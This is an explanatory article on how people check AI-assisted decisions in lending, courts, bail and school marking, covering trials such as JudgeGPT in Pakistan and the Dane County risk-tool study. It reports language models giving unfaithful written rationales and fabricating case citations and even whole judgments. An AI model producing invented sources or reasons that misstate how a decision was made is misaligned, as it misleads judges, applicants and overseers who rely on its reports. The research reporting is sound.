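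The prediction stays at 15% throughout. The bank can use repayment records to check whether 15% is accurate, but not whether £750 is the right value to put on a wrong refusal. The change also costs the bank money, because it expects a loss on every loan to someone with a risk between 10% and 20%.

Deciding which factors a model may use is a separate value judgement, and it changes the risk estimate rather than the cut-off. If a model estimates a woman's risk of default at 12% when it uses her sex and 9% when it doesn't, a bank with a 10% limit will refuse her in the first case and lend to her in the second.

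Participants in Chan's first experiment who changed their decision after reading about race and sex were more likely objecting to unequal treatment in itself than trying to avoid costly wrong refusals. The loans were interest-free, so repayment brought no profit. If a default lost the full $10,000, funding an applicant with a 90% risk of default would make sense only if a wrong refusal cost at least $90,000.

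### Which explanations help applicants find mistakes

Applicants know their own circumstances better than a loan officer does, but they can criticise only what the lender tells them. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, and the University of Warwick tested what lenders should tell applicants. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 UK adults each played five credit card applicants in turn. For each one, they read a profile and a message from the lender, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

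Two of the decisions were right, and three were wrongful refusals. In the first, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the second, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but did not reveal which items the algorithm had used. Another listed only the factors it had used, their importance, and whether each helped or hurt the application. A third added sources and averages to those factors, and the fourth also stated the exact rule behind the decision.

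| Explanation | Caught the false record | Caught the reliance on one factor | Caught the ignored income | Correct across all five cases | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| Factors used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% | 78% |
| Factors used, with sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| The same, plus the rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% | 76% |

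Nearly everyone caught the false record, whichever explanation they read. The more people learned about how the algorithm worked, the less often they caught flaws in its logic, though they felt more confident about challenging errors. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the logic check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. The last two groups' results support this. Their messages were identical except that one included the rule, and adding it reduced detection of the reliance on one factor by 12 points.

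Listing all the data may have had an advantage simply because it put the applicant's £280,000 income beside an average of about £43,000, where it would have stood out. The other explanations left out factors that the algorithm had ignored, including income, so readers had to notice it in the profile themselves.

Only the false record was an error that participants could verify. In the other two cases, the "right" answer came from the researchers' simplified model of missed payments, and a reader could reasonably have thought that a history of debt collection justified a refusal. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Someone whose own application had failed would probably read the message more carefully, but might also challenge a correct refusal.

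### What lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice*, which gives the main reasons or explains how to request them. If a report from a credit agency influenced the decision, the notice must also name the agency. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, explains that the applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute mistakes in it. An applicant like the dressmaker, whose change of surname had split her credit history, could find the error this way.

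In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, still had to give applicants specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not remove the legal duty, and the National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not dispute what the documents said.

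From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct inaccuracies, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The FCA results suggest that these rules should work well for correcting false records. They may do less for applicants whose strengths the AI ignored, if banks list only the data it used.

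The leading European ruling concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator in Austria turned down a customer, known in court as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the firm had assessed her. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the firm had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every computational step would be enough.

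The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful rationale. The florist's lender, for example, could not meet this requirement by citing a fall in income if the model had relied mostly on another lender's refusal. But a language model's written reasons may be unfaithful without the lender knowing. Even an accurate account may not tell an applicant whether the decision was wrong. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show this.

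Britain has since narrowed its version of the right. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, applicants have a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if no person was meaningfully involved in it, as Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unequal Uncertainty*. The same condition applies to their rights to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. A lender can therefore reduce its obligations to applicants by adding a human reviewer. The Act leaves unclear how much that reviewer has to do, so approving whatever the model recommends might be enough.

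### When human review discriminates

Many lenders send the cases that a model is unsure about to a person. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can put some groups at a disadvantage, even though it sounds like a protection for applicants. Models tend to be less certain about people from groups with little credit data, so those people go to human review more often. They wait longer, and the decision depends more on which officer reviews their application.

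This can happen even if the officers have no prejudice. A model's predictions might be uncertain for 100 of 1,000 good borrowers who have always lived in the country, and for 300 of 1,000 equally good borrowers who recently immigrated. If officers review these cases and wrongly refuse one in five, they will turn away 20 long-term residents and 60 immigrants. Whether review has made things worse depends on how many of the same people the model would have refused. Any prejudice among the officers would widen the gap.

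Under Britain's Equality Act, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is *indirect discrimination*, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think that hiding uncertain predictions from officers would be hard to defend, because lenders have less harmful options. They could recalibrate the model, or show officers the uncertain predictions with a warning. But an officer might treat the warning as a reason to refuse someone whom the model had narrowly favoured.

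The paper is a legal analysis of hypothetical lending, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. It says that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged, but the study it cites, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail judges. The evidence from lending is more encouraging, with Arizona State University reporting that loan officers made fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Sargeant and colleagues propose that lenders record how uncertain the model was, whether the officer agreed with it, and why. A lender could then check whether its officers override the model more often for some groups than for others.

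American law has moved away from judging lenders by such effects. In April 2026, the CFPB removed liability for *disparate impact*, the closest American equivalent of indirect discrimination, from its main fair-lending regulation. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, which took effect in July. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October to reverse it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In November, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An adverse-action notice could truthfully give "short rental history" as the reason for a refusal, but an applicant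 who sees only their own notice could not tell whether this factor excludes far more people from one group than another.

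## Judges and lawyers who check AI legal research

The reasons given in legal advice are much easier to check than a lender's reason for refusing a loan, which the applicant often has no way to check. A legal citation names a judgment or statute that anyone can look up, so courts should be a good place for professionals to catch a model's mistakes. One large trial taught judges how to catch them.

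Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. They then ran a randomised trial with 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges. Of these, 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in using it, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

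### How JudgeGPT finds its sources

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the question before the model answers. Its library holds 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, cut into passages of about two pages. A keyword search ranks the passages, and the top ten go to the model with the judge's question. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has been given. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages, so the judge can read the source.

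Retrieving judgments for the model to use makes invented cases less likely and easier to spot, but other errors can get through. A keyword search can miss an important judgment that uses different words. The model can also misread a passage, or add a claim from its training that no retrieved passage supports. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which leading commercial legal research tools that use retrieval still *hallucinated*, or produced false content, at rates of 17% to 33%.

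### What the training changed

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges saw examples of helpful and faulty answers. They practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly checked its output against the sources. They were also warned that models are especially prone to invent answers to open legal questions that are not tied to a particular law or precedent.

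After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, about four times as many as judges who had access to JudgeGPT but took only the general course. The tool's monthly users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, perhaps because newer public chatbots had overtaken it.

Compared with the general course, the training also led judges to spend a larger share of their conversations on improving text and summarising documents, and a smaller share on open legal questions. Open legal questions still made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations, compared with 17% for improving text and 4% for summarising.

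In about a fifth of conversations, judges left a substantial part of the decision to JudgeGPT. One described a dispute between two brothers over a business that their late father might have owned, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Judges sought feedback on their own drafts or reasoning in only about 4% of conversations, though such exchanges might reveal errors by either the judge or the tool. Targeted training seems to have made judges more likely to decide the case themselves and ask JudgeGPT to write up the decision.

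A model asked to choose the winner of a case may be swayed by the advocate's skill as well as the merits. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment in which Suttle and David Lillis had four AI models of varying ability argue each side of real appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Other models then acted as judges. Each advocate was equally likely to appear on either side, so a judge who responded only to the merits would have sided with each about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate typically won 58–71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model judging. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who may be swayed just as easily.

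### What each kind of help costs to check

Mehmood and colleagues encouraged editing and summarising partly because judges can verify the results more cheaply.

| Task | How a judge can check the result | What a quick check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the language of a draft | Compare it with the original draft | A small change in meaning, such as "may" becoming "must" |
| Summarise a document | Compare it with the document | A fact that the summary leaves out |
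| Find a precedent | Look up the case and read the relevant part | A later judgment that overruled it |
| Answer an open legal question | Research the question independently | An exception that the answer never mentions |

A judge who asks an AI to improve the grammar of a text can check the result quickly, because the judge already knows what the text should say. Checking a summary takes longer, because the judge has to read the whole document to find omissions, but the judge has that document and often needs to know what it says anyway.

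An open question has no such boundary. Suppose a judge asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit, and JudgeGPT answers yes with a footnote. The judge can read the cited case and confirm that it supports the answer. But to be sure that no statute, exception or later ruling changes the answer, the judge has to do the research that the tool was supposed to save. Judges also tend to ask open questions about law they don't know well, which makes a wrong answer harder to recognise.

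### More cases closed

The court records gave only the total number of cases closed in each district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges in the first targeted class, which began in March 2024. They estimated that a district would close 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had been in that class. In the median district, 20% of judges had been in it, which implies 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3% of the 29,201 cases that the average district closed in a year.

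The figure looks too large for smaller districts. The median number of judges in a district is 13, and the median caseload is 11,731 closed cases a year, or about 900 per judge. If 20% of 13 judges closed 1,848 extra cases between them, each would have closed about 700 more, an increase of nearly 80%. Help with research and drafting seems unlikely to produce that increase, especially since the judges did not report working longer hours. In an average-sized district, the same calculation gives an increase of about a third per trained judge, which is still large.

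The study also coincided with a rise in the number of cases closed across Pakistan, from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. The analysis subtracts the average change, but it measures change in cases rather than percentages, so a large district whose closures rose at the national rate would appear to have gained more than a small one. Each district's share of trained judges was not purely random either, because judges had to volunteer before the researchers could assign them to a group. The researchers found no significant link between this share and a district's earlier caseload, which makes both problems less worrying. However, their summary table lists a maximum share of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1, so the table may show numbers of judges by mistake.

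Training probably helped judges close more cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's estimate that JudgeGPT saved $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on how large that effect was, and it omits the labour cost of building and maintaining the tool.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* suggests that newer models would probably produce gains at least as large, because they write better and hallucinate less than GPT-4. That may be true, but the gains also depend on whether judges keep checking a tool that is seldom wrong.

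### Appeals and writing quality

The appeal rate did not rise, as it might have if judges had closed more cases by deciding them carelessly. It fell slightly, by less than 1% of its average of 19.4 per 1,000 closed cases. The fall was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the evidence for it disappeared under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes.

Appeals are still a weak measure of whether decisions were correct. These were appeals to other judges within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. People who lose a case may not be able to afford an appeal, or may not notice that a cited judgment fails to support the ruling. If neither the judge nor the parties noticed a model's error, the case would count as a success.

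To assess the writing, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who repeated some of the comparisons agreed with GPT-5-mini 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

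The estimate covers only 259 judges and is of borderline statistical significance. A language model may also favour text that another model has polished. The comparison covered clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning, which can all be assessed without looking up a citation. The trial therefore did not directly measure whether judges caught JudgeGPT's errors, even though checking was a central part of the course.

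### Citations to cases that do not exist

Court filings provide more direct evidence of unchecked errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 1,598 in early July. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October.

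Of those cases, 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Some of that rise may be due to courts looking harder for fake citations.

Britain has had fewer AI hallucination cases. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a $21 million High Court dispute in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

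In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the lawyers filed a motion to correct errors in their earlier filing, but did not disclose that they had used AI or apologise. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had been open in the motion. They told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately, and to disclose where it came from.

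By Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers led to a professional sanction. In the 158 with a financial penalty or an award of costs, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

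### Why nobody looked them up

The database cannot show how often lawyers check their citations, because a lawyer who catches a fake before filing never appears in it. But the cases and the burden of checking suggest several reasons why people don't check.

A full citation used to be good evidence that somebody had found the case, because the names, court and date were hard to supply otherwise. A language model can produce these details as easily for a case that doesn't exist as for a real one. Lawyers may also stop checking citations after a few checks find no errors. Suppose a model invents 2% of its citations and a lawyer's brief contains 20 of them. If the errors are independent, about a third of such briefs will contain at least one fake (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%), but a lawyer who checks only five citations will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

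Thorough checking also uses up the time the model saved. At one minute per case, a lawyer could confirm that 20 cases exist in 20 minutes, but reading each one to confirm that it supports the argument would take five hours at 15 minutes per case. A lawyer facing a deadline might reasonably do only the quick check, but many of the lawyers in the database apparently did neither.

Some people have trouble getting access to the court records they need to check AI research. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the lawyers turned to ChatGPT after finding that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal judgments. They cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. People who represent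 themselves usually have less access and no legal training. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that they often use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

Some lawyers may use AI without thinking of it as AI research. In late 2026, a senior prosecutor for England and Wales cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the precedent apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Lawyers may also assume that a product made for their profession has already checked its answers. In *United States v. Farris*, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. Only 117 of the American cases involving lawyers name the tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name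 a product sold to lawyers.

Lawyers have opponents with a strong reason to look up their citations, but when a judge relies on an invented or misread case, nobody might check it until an appeal, if there is one. This makes verification training especially important for judges. Suttle cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of American judges already use AI tools in their work.

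### Better tools and the errors they leave

The choice of tool can reduce the amount of checking needed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and both made them more productive on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but contained some invented material. Students using Vincent AI made about as many errors of that kind as students working without AI. The researchers suggested combining reasoning models with retrieval, as many newer tools now do.

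Software can also do the simplest check. Charlotin has built a program that looks for false references, and the Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for comparing AI output with real court records. Some courts are making the check an explicit duty. UNC Law Library describes a new American court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

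A case can exist and still not support the argument it is cited for. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common error, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer deleted the quotation marks around invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). A program that looked only for non-existent cases or quotations could have passed the corrected version. Someone had to compare the brief's claims with the law to catch the remaining errors.

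## Risk scores and recommendations in bail and sentencing

A judge who sets bail has to predict what someone will do, and can't look up the answer the way a judge can check a citation by reading the case. Some American courts give judges a *pretrial risk tool* to help. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about an arrested person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex. It gives one score for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new crime, each with six levels, plus a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

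A second formula turns the scores into a recommended decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is between a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, and *cash bail*, which the person must pay to get out.

The PSA is far simpler than a language model. The PSA's designers appear to have estimated the weight of each fact by statistical regression and then rounded the weights to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). A judge can override the recommendation but can't raise an objection and get a revised answer.

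### From a score to a decision

The scores are predictions, so researchers can test them. One common test measures how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who went on to offend or miss court than to one who did neither. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In an earlier review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools, including the PSA, were right between 64% and 73% of the time.

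The recommendation adds a judgement about how much risk justifies cash bail. Suppose a tool estimates that someone has a 35% chance of a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that data cannot settle whether 35% is high. That depends on how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, a trade-off similar to the one the bank makes when it sets its cut-off for loans.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the PSA's second formula accounts for local resources and local tolerance of misbehaviour. Two counties could therefore make opposite recommendations for the same person even if they gave that person the same scores.

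The choice of what to predict matters too. Studies often count new arrests because many crimes go unreported, but arrests also depend on how much policing an area gets.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers including Kosuke Imai of Harvard University ran the first randomised trial of such a tool with real judges. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared 1,891 first arrests from the trial, and the percentages below are calculated from their counts.

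| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

"Released" here means that the judge gave a signature bond. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw the PSA. They set cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, so the overall rate of cash bail stayed about the same.

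### Counting errors when some outcomes are unseen

To judge whether these decisions were better, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Court records show these arrests. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. No record can show this, because nobody knows what that person would have done.

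Random assignment gets around the problem when comparing judges with and without the tool. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges release 600 people who stay out of trouble without the tool and 620 with it. Because assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If that number is 750, there are 150 false positives without the tool and 130 with it. If it is 700, there are 100 and 80. In both cases there are 20 fewer false positives with the tool, even though the totals remain unknown.

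This works only if the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, and if one case does not influence another. If a judge learned from some cases how the PSA scores defendants and applied that to the others, the comparison would miss part of the PSA's effect.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers could still compare it with the judge. Where the two agree, they make the same errors, so only disagreements matter. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a judge releases 200 people for whom the tool recommends cash bail, and the police later arrest 60 of them. Cash bail would have been unnecessary for the other 140. The judge also sets cash bail for 90 people whom the tool would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers can only work out the two extremes:

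| If the judge had released those 90 | Tool's false positives compared with the judge's | Tool's false negatives compared with the judge's | Tool's total errors compared with the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrests | 50 more | 60 fewer | 10 fewer |
| All 90 arrested | 140 more | 30 more | 170 more |

Following the tool would lead to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions at both extremes, but it is unclear whether the tool or the judge makes fewer errors overall. If a false positive is considered more than 1.2 times as bad as a false negative, the judge does better at both extremes. In the real trial, random assignment also narrowed the range between the extremes, because judges in one group sometimes released the kinds of people that judges in the other group did not.

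### No gain for the judge, and a harsher tool

Seeing the PSA did not significantly change judges' false positives, false negatives or total errors. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail (false positives) than the judges imposed, while false negatives generally did not differ significantly. The increase in false positives was especially clear for non-white defendants, for whom the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judges'.

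According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the PSA gives worse decisions. For new crimes, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if one considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive, though it never favours the PSA. The paper's 2024 version gives a similar ratio of 1.63 for missed court dates, but only 0.35 for violent crime. Violent crime followed only 5% of the arrests, so by that measure nearly all cash bail is unnecessary and a tool that often recommends cash bail performs badly.

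Some of the harshness may come from the cut-off rather than the scores. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, although only 25% of defendants were arrested again. A county could raise the cut-off without changing anyone's score. Comparing the two percentages is a little misleading, however, because the PSA is also meant to prevent missed court dates, which may justify cash bail that looks unnecessary based on new arrests alone.

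The researchers also looked for cases in which showing judges the PSA would help. They found that judges should see it only when the defendant's risks of missing court and committing a new crime are both fairly high and the violence warning is present. Even this policy would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point.

They then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, and asked it to decide. It also would have imposed unnecessary cash bail far more often than the judges did. They told the model to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining "too high", so its answers combined a prediction with a cut-off that nobody had chosen. A current model might predict better, but it would still need a cut-off.

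These results come from a single county and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers describe them as an illustration of their method, not the final findings.

### Other evidence from bail and sentencing

The null result is typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. An earlier review of 22 studies linked the tools to somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

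Better predictions could, in principle, help much more. In a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people facing minor charges and jailing low-risk people facing serious ones. A simulation suggested that a machine-learning model could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. That model was much more complex than the PSA, and no judge used it, so the study doesn't conflict with the Dane County trial.

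Judges often override the tools, and using information the tools lack can make their decisions better or worse. In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicted misconduct poorly.

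Sentencing is harder to assess because judges also consider punishment and deterrence. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges who departed from its advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. If judges had always followed it, there would probably have been less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending, a tradeoff the state's legislature had broadly wanted.

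Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this research, and note that the Virginia tool's influence shrank over time. But frequent overrides are weak evidence against over-reliance, because a judge who rejects a quarter of a tool's recommendations may still accept the wrong ones. Judges in Dane County did not seem to get better at choosing which to reject.

### What a judge adds besides accuracy

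Courts have reasons to keep a judge even when a tool predicts just as well. The first analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), mentions human agency and accountability. In slides from a later talk, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something" accountable.

The public also seems to care who decides. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to assess bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer did very little. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid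 Judges*, also found that people viewed combined human–AI decisions much like human ones.

The reassurance closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In a seminar summary of the same research, Hermstrüwer (2026) reports that Black participants rated the combined courts as less fair than white participants did.

On one reading of these results, people are right to value the judge's presence. A judge can hear the defendant, consider facts that the tool lacks, and answer for the decision. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* connects the use of AI in courts to the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, and argues that AI judging could weaken people's sense that procedures are fair. The Dane County judges disagreed with the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and they imposed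 less unnecessary cash bail than its recommendations would have led to.

The other reading is that the judge's presence makes a machine's decision look legitimate. If people valued the judge's scrutiny, a thorough review should seem fairer to them than a brief one, but participants did not judge it fairer. Chen and colleagues warn that a court could use a nominal review to win acceptance for a flawed algorithm, which they call "human-washing". Bankers at the German savings bank similarly made customers more willing to follow advice without making the advice more accurate.

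In the experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered an AI judge fairer if it held a hearing or gave decisions they could interpret. But people thought human judges were fairer more because they believed them to be accurate and thorough than because they doubted an AI would let people speak or understand them. If so, a human judge's cursory review seems fairer than it is, because people assume the judge was careful.

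*Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that giving sufficiently individual reasons also made public decisions seem fairer, and that the effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones. But a rationale can seem personal without reflecting how the decision was actually made, so such reasons can also help a bad procedure gain acceptance.

These experiments all measured the impressions of people reading about decisions. Defendants, whose own freedom is at stake, might pay more attention to how long the judge spent on the case. A court could also record when its judges override the tool, as Sargeant and colleagues propose for lenders, because judges who almost never do so may be adding little to the decision.

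### Precedent and sympathy

A judge and a model may also differ on which factors should affect a decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Like law students in the same experiment, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. The federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

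The human result is imprecise because the 31 judges were spread over four versions, and GPT-4o is much older than the models of December 2026, which may respond differently. Whether someone prefers GPT-4o's habit or the judges' depends on whether they think judges should apply the law as written or temper it with mercy, so neither habit is a failure of ability in the way that a missed tumour is. A court that relied on one model would also apply the same habit to every defendant, whereas human judges vary in how lenient they are.

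## Teachers who correct AI marks

Teachers, like judges, sometimes make allowances, such as marking a pupil who has been ill a little more generously. An unexpected mark can therefore be a mistake or deliberate. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tried to separate the two in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving 1,339 Greek teachers a mark that was wrong by simple arithmetic.

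### A mark that doesn't add up

Each teacher saw one pupil's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The exercise had five parts, worth two points each, and a list showed which parts were correct. In both versions, a first marker had given the answers 5 out of 10. Four parts were correct in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair mark was 2.

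The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Because the researchers had made up the 5, the results depend on what teachers believe about AI and not on how well any model marks.

The main measure was the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

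gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

In the harsh version, a teacher who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 or 9 had a gap of 1.

| First mark of 5/10 | Fair mark | Average gap when a "colleague" gave it | Average gap when "AI" gave it | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 larger for AI (0.10 to 0.50 larger) |
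| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 smaller for AI (0.63 smaller to 0.41 larger) |

The headline result is a 22% larger gap for harsh marks when the label said AI. That figure uses a difference of 0.30, adjusted for teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. The size of the adjustment is a little surprising, because random assignment should already have made the groups similar, and the true effect may well be nearer 14%.

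Either way, the label had a small effect compared with the error. If every teacher had either left the harsh mark at 5 or corrected it to 8, the plain averages would mean that 46% left a colleague's mark alone and 53% left the AI's. Many teachers let a visible mistake stand whoever had made it, like the doctors who trusted a false label despite the results in front of them. No group marked the work without seeing a 5 first, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the first mark caused.

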